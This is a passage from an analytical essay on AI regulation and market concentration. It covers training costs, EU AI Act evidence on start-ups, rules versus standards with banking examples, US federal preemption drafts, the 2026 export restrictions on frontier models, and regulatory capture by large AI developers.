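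New entrants are much more common in open-weight models and applications. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts over three million of them. But many are adaptations of a few base models, and Menlo estimated that open models handled only about a tenth of business use. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) found that after generative AI spread, start-up formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to it than in less exposed ones. A growing share of those start-ups sold new AI products.

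Investment is far more concentrated than the start-ups are. Very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026). HumanXAI (2026), citing Crunchbase data, reports that three companies received 83% of the world's venture capital in February 2026. OpenAI raised $110 billion that month, nearly twice what all European start-ups raised in 2025. The February figures overstate the usual concentration because the month was exceptional.

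### Why so few companies train frontier models

AI is concentrated mainly because training is expensive. At the rental prices used earlier, a leading model that takes about 10²⁷ FLOP to train would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion on H100 chips, and less on newer chips. The developer also has to pay for experiments and failed attempts before it sells anything.

A textbook model of competition shows how a fixed cost limits the number of firms. Suppose customers spend *S* a year on a product and *n* identical firms sell it, so each firm's sales are *S/n*. As more firms enter, prices fall. In the simplest version of the model, each firm keeps a fraction 1/*n* of its sales as profit before fixed costs, or *S/n*² in total. New firms enter until this profit only just covers the yearly fixed cost *F*, which gives

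*n* = √(*S/F*)

If customers spend $50 billion a year and each firm's fixed cost is $2 billion, the market has room for five firms. If spending quadruples to $200 billion, the number only doubles to ten. In AI it may be fewer than ten, because developers tend to respond to a bigger market by training bigger models, which raises the fixed cost too.

Few start-ups can raise such sums without help from an established company. According to *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), running the free version of ChatGPT cost OpenAI an estimated $700,000 a day after it became popular, and in January 2023 the company accepted $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy cloud services only from Microsoft and to hand over 75% of its profits until Microsoft had recovered its investment. The two companies have since changed these terms. OpenAI's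 need for computing power has increased about fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI.

Data and distribution favour established firms too. Google can train a model on data from its own search engine, run it on its own chips and offer it to everyone with an Android phone. A start-up may have to license data from one company, rent chips from another and sell through an app store whose owner makes a competing product.

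Customers may also be reluctant to leave a supplier. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, point out that companies build prompts, tools and working routines around a model and must redo much of this work if they switch. If a rival model would save a company €50,000 a year but switching would cost €120,000, the company would need almost two and a half years to recover the cost, and by then both models will be obsolete. Still, Anthropic's growth from 12% to 40% of business spending in two years suggests that switching is not always this hard, although it may have won mostly new customers.

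### Compliance costs next to training costs

A frontier developer that employed 50 people on compliance at $400,000 each and paid $5 million for outside evaluations would spend $25 million a year. That is many times the Future Society's estimate of about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but still less than 2% of the cost of one leading training run.

We can use the same formula to compare this with a market for hiring software. The figures below are invented, though €150,000 is within the range estimated earlier for a 20-person firm.

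| | Frontier models | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' yearly spending | $50 billion | €10 million |
| Yearly fixed cost before regulation | $2 billion | €200,000 |
| Yearly compliance cost | $25 million | €150,000 |
| Firms before regulation | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Firms after regulation | 4.97 | 5.3 |

Compliance would have to cost each frontier developer more than $1.1 billion a year to reduce the number of firms from five to four. In hiring software, a compliance cost of €150,000 is enough to reduce the number from seven to five, which raises the HHI from about 1,430 to 2,000. Concern about competition is therefore much more justified for ordinary high-risk systems than for frontier models, even though most of the public debate is about frontier models.

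Delaying releases could change this. If a frontier model earns back its $1.4 billion cost in the six months before rivals catch up, a one-month delay costs the developer a sixth of that, or more than $230 million. The three American state laws don't make developers wait for approval, but a law that lets the government block releases might, and waiting would be hardest on a start-up with one model.

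### What the timing shows

Concentration at the frontier came before the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and California's law, which took effect in January 2026, so these laws are unlikely to have created it. In May 2025 Corrigan described the American market for general-purpose models as relatively concentrated, with a handful of start-ups and large technology companies making the best ones. The five largest owners of AI chips had also been increasing their share since early 2024.

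Cloud computing has become more concentrated, but this is weak evidence that regulation adds to concentration, because the AI laws place few duties on companies for renting out computers. Synergy Research Group reported that the three largest providers' combined share rose by one point a year, from 61% in late 2023 to 63% in late 2025, and then jumped to 67% by mid-2026. Part of the jump may come from a change in measurement. Synergy figures published in February 2024 put the three at 66% for the end of 2023, well above the 61% in its later series for a few months earlier.

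The timing test shows that AI laws didn't start the concentration, but not whether they will slow its decline. Companies can also react to a law years before it applies, and the EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and four months is too short to learn much about who enters or leaves a market.

### Did the AI Act discourage start-ups?

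The most worrying result comes from a December 2025 thesis by two students in Milan. They used Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023 to compare the EU with the United States before and after the Commission proposed the Act. Start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States, and the result held up in several checks, including a comparison with the rest of the world. The GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect in the same data.

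The number of new European companies can rise even as it falls relative to America's. Suppose both places had 1,000 new AI firms a year, and a boom then raised the number to 1,200 in Europe and 1,500 in America. Europe's number would have fallen by 20% relative to America's, despite growing by 200. Such a boom began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within the period that the students counted as "after the proposal". America had most of the leading laboratories, so it probably benefited more. The war in Ukraine also raised European energy prices in 2022.

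Europe's shortage of capital makes the comparison harder to interpret. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), American venture funding came to €1.33 trillion between 2020 and 2025, with 34% going to AI. Europe's came to €252 billion, with 18% going to AI. AI therefore received about €450 billion in the US and €45 billion in Europe. If Europe had also put 34% into AI, AI would have received only €86 billion there, so most of the gap comes from Europe's smaller total rather than a particular reluctance to fund AI.

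The students' method subtracts any difference that stays the same over time, so a constant shortage of capital would not bias it. But generative AI made many companies more expensive to build, so the same shortage may have hurt more after 2022 than before. European investors provide most of the money for AI start-ups in rounds below €10 million, but their participation drops to 26% in deals above €25 million.

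European funding data can also depend heavily on a few entries. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* reports that IT infrastructure accounts for 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's 27 member states. One investor-country combination explains most of the difference. A researcher who missed this could mistake one country's data-centre deals for a change across Europe.

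Using America as the unaffected group is also a problem. The economist Jan Eeckhout told a Kent Clark Center panel that technology firms may well adopt EU rules worldwide. If so, the Act burdens some American start-ups too, and the comparison understates its effect. A better test would compare new firms in high-risk fields such as hiring with those in low-risk fields such as games, within Europe as well as between Europe and America.

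### Products, patents and share prices

Other studies have not found the harm that the Milan result would suggest. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) studied healthcare AI in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, published in *AI & Society*. They used six years of data on approved devices, new patent filings and venture funding to look for a change after the EU announced the Act. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that average values in one source, from the OECD, differed between EU and non-EU countries.

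The AI Act's effect is hard to isolate in healthcare, because the EU's new Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the Act. Critics say the device regulation places disproportionate barriers in the way of innovation, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026). Approvals did not drop, as they should have if both laws had strongly discouraged new products, which is mildly reassuring. But rapid growth in medical AI could have hidden a loss. In the United States, the number of authorised AI devices has roughly doubled every two to three years, to about 1,450 at the end of 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. The law firm nevertheless argues that American device rules are concentrating the market. That could be true despite the growth if a few companies own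 most of the devices.

Tomić and Dragičević found that European AI patent applications in 2021 were 98% above their 2016–2020 average, while American ones were 79% above. I give this very little weight as evidence about the Act, because a patent filed in 2021 usually rests on research that began before the Commission's proposal in April of that year, and the EU was also spending heavily on research and computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević also compared the EU with an artificial "EU" built from a weighted average of America, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The real EU did slightly better, but when they repeated the exercise on eleven other countries, the EU's result ranked seventh of twelve, which is what chance might produce.

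Share prices offer more direct evidence about competition, because they reflect which companies investors expect to do well. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines stock returns around the April 2021 proposal. In such studies, researchers predict each share's return from general market movements and attribute any difference between the actual and predicted returns to the news. If a share was predicted to rise by 0.5% but rose by 1.2%, they attribute 0.7 percentage points to the news.

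Companies that combined a strong presence in the EU with fast AI hiring had higher returns than others. The effect was larger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. Investors apparently thought that knowing how to deal with European regulators had become more valuable, and a new firm lacks that knowledge. This supports the view that the Act creates a barrier to entry, but the barrier protects experienced companies, which are not always the largest. A medium-sized German software company might gain an advantage over a much larger American one that had done little business in Europe. The returns reflect what investors expected in 2021, when the Act was still a draft with no rules for general-purpose models.

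### How developers say they have responded

Most developers who share models publicly seem to have done little about the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, along with discussions and change records, up to September 2026, and found just over 1,500 genuine mentions of the Act. Developers who mentioned it usually wrote about who was responsible for complying and seldom about how they complied. Some wrote that the Act didn't apply to them.

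This makes it unlikely that paperwork has driven many of these developers away. Their duties are light, because providers of free open-source models below the systemic-risk tier need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. But a developer could comply without naming the Act, and the search cannot detect models that developers chose not to publish.

Surveys of founders are less encouraging. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60% had not. They did so mainly because of data handling and safety checks. Since the Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, some of these developers were probably responding to the GDPR or preparing for rules that the EU later postponed.

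Articles about the burden on start-ups can make this evidence look more plentiful than it is, because several appear to draw on the ACT survey discussed earlier. The FII Institute repeats the one-third figure, and TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites yearly losses of €94,000 to €322,000 per firm, which matches the survey's mistaken estimate converted into euros.

A mistaken fear of the Act can still stop a founder from launching a product. The FII Institute mentions a study in which nearly a third of EU AI start-ups thought their products were high-risk, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be. Some of these start-ups were probably wrong, though start-ups may build riskier products than average. Partners in appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* also warned that affected companies were considering leaving the EU, but a survey of intentions can't show how many left.

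### Could rules make the market less concentrated?

Rules that apply only to the largest developers raise costs for the leaders but not for their challengers. In principle that reduces concentration, but an extra $25 million a year will hardly slow a company that spends billions on training. Such rules could even hurt small firms if they led a large developer to withhold an open-weight model. When Meta declined to release some models in Europe in 2024, its main complaint concerned the use of Europeans' data under the GDPR, though critics often blame the AI Act.

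Rules might help new firms more by giving buyers a reason to trust them. Suppose a bank thinks that hiring software from an unknown start-up has a 20% chance of leading to a €1 million discrimination claim, compared with 5% for software from an established supplier. The start-up has to charge €150,000 less to compete. If a certificate lowers the bank's estimate of the start-up's risk to 8%, the discount falls to €30,000. The certificate is then worth €120,000 per customer, and two such customers would more than cover a €150,000 compliance cost. But this works only if the bank believes the certificate, and the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

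Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) predicts that the Act will make Europe less dependent on American providers, provided that Europe also reforms its capital markets. Less dependence on America would not necessarily mean less concentration, because the market would become more concentrated if one European company replaced three American ones.

The most promising rules for competition target the causes of concentration. Burnat and Davidson model a buyer who can monitor an AI supplier but finds it expensive to leave. In their worked example, making switching easier reduces the chance of harm from 37% to 27%, because the buyer has more reason to look for faults and the supplier has more reason to fix them. The percentages depend on numbers they chose for illustration, and the model doesn't include new suppliers entering the market. But a rule that let customers take their data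 and fine-tuning records to another supplier could plausibly improve both safety and competition.

Governments can also require dominant firms to share what they own. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, to license more than 7,800 patents royalty-free. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in later inventions building on those patents outside telecommunications, with small and medium-sized companies contributing a significant share. He suggests similar aims for AI, including more competition among computing providers and open access to the platforms through which companies sell AI products. Sharing frontier models would require more care than sharing telephone patents, because forcing a developer to publish a dangerous model would help attackers as well as competitors.

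## When do simple rules work better than detailed ones?

If compliance costs weigh most on small firms that sell AI for ordinary uses, simpler rules seem likely to help. People who ask for simple rules may want different things: a short text, few duties, a clear test of whom the law covers, or one regime instead of many. A law that is simple in one of these ways can be complicated in another.

### Four meanings of "simple"

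Suppose a legislature passes a one-sentence law: anyone who uses AI to make an important decision about a person must take reasonable care to be fair. A 20-person firm that sells hiring software can't tell from this law whether ranking applicants counts as making a decision, or whether marking people down for gaps in their work history is unfair. The firm might spend $20,000 on 40 hours of a lawyer's time, at $500 an hour, and still not get a definite answer. A 60-page law with a list of uses and a two-page checklist for hiring software might require only four hours of the lawyer's time, which would cost $2,000, because most of the pages would concern other products.

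Cutting duties can also make a law longer and its coverage harder to work out. The EU's 2026 relief for smaller firms lightened some duties, but a founder must now check the firm's staff, turnover, assets and owners to see which relief it qualifies for. Britain has no AI statute, but a start-up there may have to satisfy several regulators.

A single national regime may need many pages. In June 2026 members of the US Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would replace some state laws with federal ones. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some of that length came from other subjects, such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

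Small firms probably benefit least from a law being short and most from a clear test of whether it covers them, because a firm that knows it isn't covered doesn't need to read the rest.

### Why the number of firms matters

Lawyers distinguish between a *rule*, which settles in advance what people must do, and a *standard*, which leaves a court or regulator to settle it afterwards. "Do not drive above 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. (Confusingly, the "technical standards" that support the EU AI Act are closer to rules in this sense.)

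In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create than standards but less work to use. Legislators have to find the right answer before anyone acts when they write a rule. Under a standard, each person has to work out what it means for them, and a court has to do so again when there is a dispute.

If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard and saves each firm *s* in legal advice, it pays for itself when it applies to more than *W/s* firms. For example, a rule that costs $5 million more to write and saves each firm $50,000 pays for itself when it applies to more than 100 firms.

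| Firms under the law | Extra cost of writing the rule | Total saving for firms | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $0.25 million | loss of $4.75 million |
| 100 | $5 million | $5 million | zero |
| 5,000 | $5 million | $250 million | gain of $245 million |

Precise rules suit the thousands of small companies that sell or use AI for hiring, lending or medicine, but broad standards are better for the handful of frontier developers, because they can afford lawyers and their technology changes quickly. If a rule becomes outdated in half the expected time, each firm saves only $25,000 and the number of firms needed to break even rises to 200.

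Kaplow gives another reason to write precise rules for small firms. People are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A founder who can't afford $20,000 for advice may guess, and the public loses protection if the guess is wrong.

Mistakes matter as well as legal fees. A precise rule covers some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct. A ban on using gaps in work history would stop a hiring firm from considering that an applicant for a pilot's job hadn't flown for ten years, but would still let it penalise people for their postcode. If a frontier developer misread a standard, even once, the damage could far exceed $5 million, so a precise rule might be worth writing even for five developers if legislators knew what it should contain. Rules on protecting models from theft may be one such case, since security experts already know many of the necessary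 measures.

Britain and the EU have both given small firms something closer to broad standards than to precise rules. The British white paper's five principles apply to companies of every size, so a start-up with four staff has to interpret "fairness" for itself. The EU's high-risk duties are more specific, but without the delayed technical standards, firms would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate data checks or human oversight.

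Kaplow also separates precision from complexity. A single speed limit is a simple rule, while a table of limits for different roads, vehicles and weather is a complex one. A start-up asking for simple law might want the speed limit, which would tell it what to do. A large company making the same request might want "drive at a safe speed", which would leave the start-up to work out what speed is safe.

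### Principles first at the frontier

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined the choice between broad standards and detailed rules for frontier AI before any of the American state laws existed. They call broad standards "principles", for example that frontier systems should be safe and secure. A rule would require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular procedure.

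They argue that regulators should decide separately how precise each requirement should be, and they examine nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security and reports of vulnerabilities. For instance, a reporting deadline can be exact from the start, even if nobody knows yet which tests a developer should run. They advise governments to begin mainly with principles, have regulators and outsiders watch closely how developers follow them, and urgently hire people who understand the technology. The law should probably become more rule-based as knowledge improves.

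Schuett and colleagues' advice depends on seven assumptions. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They also assume that developers are in the best position to invent safety practices, but that their incentives differ from the public's. Finally, they assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

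The last assumption is reasonable for a company with billions in revenue but doubtful for a start-up in Europe's top tier, which would have to decide for itself what counts as an adequate evaluation of serious risks.

The American state laws mostly followed the first part of this advice. They combine safety frameworks that large developers design themselves with exact thresholds and reporting deadlines. States have been slower to adopt close outside scrutiny, and only Illinois will require audits.

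### Evidence from banking

The best evidence that simple rules can work better comes from bank regulation. Regulators want banks to have enough *capital* (roughly, the shareholders' own money) to absorb losses. The simpler measure, the *leverage ratio*, compares capital with all of a bank's assets, while a *risk-weighted ratio* gives safe assets a lower weight than risky ones.

A hypothetical bank has $50 billion in government bonds, $50 billion in business loans and $4 billion in capital. Its leverage ratio is 4 ÷ 100 = 4%. If bonds are weighted at zero and loans at 100%, its risk-weighted ratio is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%.

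International rules on risk weights, which banking authorities agree in Basel, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England asked whether the extra detail helped to identify weak banks. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by keeping it at a constant angle of sight, without calculating wind speed or rotation.

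"The Dog and the Frisbee" examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government help. Before the crisis, these 37 banks' risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. An even simpler measure, the market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets, explained about ten times as much of the difference between the two groups as the risk-weighted ratio did.

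Complex formulas can do badly because they have many numbers to estimate from little data. A formula with thousands of risk weights may match past data well by fitting chance events, which makes it unreliable in the next crisis. In simulations, Aikman et al. later found that simple methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were limited and extreme losses were relatively common.

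The result was different among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for detailed formulas to work, or that American banks, which already had to obey a leverage limit, may have responded by buying riskier assets.

A model that combined several indicators of a bank's health did poorly at predicting American bank failures when it learned from only 100 banks. It was less accurate than assuming that every bank had the same chance of failing. With 1,000 banks it was more accurate than that assumption, but less accurate than a single measure of how much cash and similar assets a bank held. This is good evidence against complicated formulas, but it does not test whether banks had gamed the leverage limit.

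Gaming is a serious problem for both simple and detailed rules. Kwak (2012) reports that supporters of simple limits consider them easier to monitor and harder to game. But if the bank in the example swaps its bonds for more business loans, it becomes riskier while its leverage ratio stays at 4%. If its own model assigns the loans a weight of only 50%, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 16% even though the bank hasn't changed. Banks also exploited the 1988 rules, which were simple. Many of the large banks in the study had no leverage limit before the crisis, so they had little reason to manipulate that ratio. It might have predicted failure less well if regulators had relied on it.

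AI regulators have even less experience of disasters than bank regulators, so there is reason to distrust any formula that combines twenty test scores into one measure of danger. But the leverage ratio is useful because researchers could compare it with 37 bank failures. Nobody has done this for training compute, so simplicity alone doesn't make a compute threshold a good predictor of danger.

The banking evidence supports simple rules more than broad principles. A leverage limit is precise, whereas much of the complexity in the later Basel rules came from letting banks measure risk with their own models. That is a worrying precedent for laws that let AI developers decide which risks are acceptable. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the developers' frameworks but add a few exact minimum requirements that no framework could lower, such as a deadline for reporting a stolen model.

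### One federal law or many state laws?

Start-up groups and their investors say that differing state laws impose a cost that wealthy companies can bear more easily. That cost depends more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are. Suppose a start-up sells in 20 states that each have an AI law, and advice on each different law costs $5,000. If all 20 laws differ, the start-up pays $100,000. If the other 19 states copy the first state's law, and checking each copy costs $500, it pays $14,500.

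Most of the support for the start-ups' claim is testimony from founders and investors. The ACT survey's figure for delayed American launches doesn't separate the effect of differences between states from that of regulation in general. The three frontier laws are weak evidence for the claim, since they share most of their definitions and leave out nearly all start-ups.

A better example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply along with the largest laboratories, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan, a Democrat, was promoting a bill that would override the law. AB 2013 does show that a state law on AI development can reach very small firms, but a high-level summary may take only a few days to write.

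Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act. For three years, their June draft would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* adds that laws of general application and many chatbot laws would also survive.

In return, the draft would impose federal duties on large frontier developers. Roll Call reports that companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering risks from the models they use internally as well as those they sell. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that broke the federal law for 30 days might owe $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

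This would do little for many of the start-ups whose costs people cite in favour of preemption. A 20-person hiring firm would still have to follow every state's rules on hiring software, because those rules govern how the software is used. A start-up that trains its own models would gain more, since it would no longer have to follow AB 2013. Firms might also adapt to the federal regime and then face new state laws when it ended after three years.

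Critics replied that preemption removes protections unless the federal duties are strong enough to replace them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts.

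This objection is very strong against the moratorium that some Republicans proposed in 2025. The moratorium would have overridden most AI-specific state laws and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in the words of the Institute for Law & AI. The objection is weaker against the June draft, whose duties for large developers resemble those in the state laws and carry potentially higher penalties. Under the draft, states would mainly lose the power to respond to new dangers in how companies develop AI for three years, which is a long time in this industry. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

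Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. An announcement on Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI audits, praising its narrower preemption and strong auditing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the changes but objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. California and Illinois already protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, so it matters a great deal whether the final text preserves those protections.

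The Senate's draft instead combines preemption with a power to block unsafe models. Stan reports that a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court, and that the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts.

### When the government acts without written rules

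In June 2026 the United States had no federal statute written for frontier AI, but its developers were not necessarily among the most lightly regulated in the world.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for reviewing new models. The White House had called off an earlier signing about three hours before the ceremony, according to Lawfare. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the final order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

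Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says OpenAI restricted the launch at the government's request, while PYMNTS reports that the administration pressured OpenAI and approved the partners. The department ended the restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June, according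 to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic and the US government disagree about whether the danger justified the directive to suspend access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company believed somebody had found a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the government's side as described by David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that people could get around the safeguards and use the model as a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outsiders have not had enough technical evidence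 to settle the disagreement.

Critics called the restrictions ad hoc, and their reasons hold even if the danger was real. The order applied to one company, and nobody published a test that other developers could use to judge whether they were next. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* objected that private, one-off orders leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal authority was plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to set standards and a process.

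The order's legal basis was also unusual. For years the Commerce Department had advised that using software over the internet did not normally count as exporting it. One of the regulations cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

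Some critics of the administration's approach had their own interests. Senate Democrats, who called it "unfocused, ad hoc" (quoted in Gioino, 2026), are the administration's political opponents. AI executives, who told Politico that it was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*), would naturally prefer rules they could plan for. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that doesn't sell AI models, reached a similar view. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best".

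Suppose a laboratory earns $5 billion a year, half of it from two models. If such a restriction forced it to withdraw them for 18 days and no customers switched to its other models, it would lose roughly $123 million in revenue, over a hundred times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Small firms that had built products on those models would lose access to them overnight, and no revenue threshold would protect these firms. Greenberg Traurig advised both AI customers and developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality and how they would keep operating if a model became unavailable.

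The letter was simple by most of the earlier definitions, because it was short, imposed one main duty and came from one department. But it had no general test of coverage. It also wasn't a broad standard in Kaplow's sense, because under a standard everyone knows in advance what a court or regulator will judge. For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence against the approach Schuett and colleagues recommend, which combines published principles with close oversight.

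The government's defenders can fairly argue that detailed rules are too slow for a sudden threat, because an ordinary regulation usually requires public consultation, while a letter of this kind takes effect at once. But a statute could create an emergency power with limits. It could let the government suspend a model for 14 days, require the government to give the developer its evidence, and require court approval for any longer ban. New AI rules would not be enough by themselves, because the government could still use export law to suspend models unless Congress also restricted that use.

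The administration had finished its voluntary testing framework by early August. Developers can learn from it what the government wants to test, but not when the government might order a model off the market. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control listing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could see which models were likely to need a licence.

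## Do large AI companies gain from being regulated?

Large AI developers have been asking for rules since 2023, long before the improvised restrictions of June 2026. Critics accuse them of two nearly opposite things. One is that they want safety rules because rules keep challengers out. The other is that they block rules that would bind almost no one else, with help from investors who talk about the burden on start-ups. Both could be true, of different companies or of the same company in different years.

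### When a rule is worth asking for

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call *regulatory capture*. For example, an industry can get the state to keep out new competitors. Stigler noted that the American airline regulator had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Customers seldom resist, because each loses so little. If a rule earns four companies $5 million each and costs 20 million customers $2 each, the customers together lose twice as much as the companies gain, but only the companies have enough at stake to hire lobbyists.

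Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains why a firm might want a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In the classic example, coal mining, large mechanised mines used little labour per ton, so they could afford a high industry-wide union wage, while small mines that relied on manual work could not.

For a large company to gain from a rule, the rule has to cost its rivals more relative to their size. Suppose a rule costs every maker of hiring software $50,000 a year. A large maker that sells 10,000 licences pays $5 per licence, while a rival that sells 500 pays $100. If enough small rivals close for the large maker to charge $40 more per licence, it gains $35 per licence, or $350,000 a year. But if the market stays too competitive for it to raise its price, it loses $50,000 a year, even though its rivals are worse off.

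If the law exempts the small rivals, their costs don't rise and the large maker loses $50,000. A law that binds only the leaders is therefore a poor way to keep start-ups out, but it can still help one leader against another. Suppose one laboratory already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and another spends $5 million. A law requiring $20 million of tests a year adds nothing to the first laboratory's costs and $15 million to the second's. The first gains commercially, and the public may gain too. A company may also back a mild law to head off a harsh one, which can benefit the company even if it hurts no rival.

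Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how moral and commercial interests can combine to support the same regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal shops. Neither the bootleggers' profits nor the Baptists' sincerity shows whether a ban is good or bad. But a sincere Baptist would want the police to enforce the ban against everyone, while a bootlegger would want them to enforce it only against the shops.

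### How the leading developers have behaved

OpenAI's first proposal looked a lot like the entry control that Stigler described. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain capability level. *Governance of superintelligence*, which OpenAI published six days later, said companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should need no licences or audits. This would have spared small developers, but a start-up whose model reached the threshold would have needed a government licence to compete with OpenAI, whose products were already on sale.

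OpenAI was less enthusiastic about laws likely to apply to it. Reuters reported the same month that Altman had said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he backed down within days. That June, Time reported that the company had lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk tier. By March 2025, OpenAI was asking the White House for relief from state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

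OpenAI has since published a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Those requirements would place little burden on OpenAI until somebody developed the methods. The lack of methods may only reflect an immature science, since Anthropic also admits that no mature system of independent evaluators exists.

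California's SB 1047 is a useful test of the first accusation, because it would have covered the most expensive models and very few start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though they should have supported it if they had expected it to protect them. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These responses fit Salop and Scheffman's condition well, but not a plot to shut out start-ups, since the bill would have raised costs for the leaders and hardly anyone else. Start-up investors also opposed it, partly because they feared that legal risk would stop companies like Meta from publishing the models that start-ups adapt.

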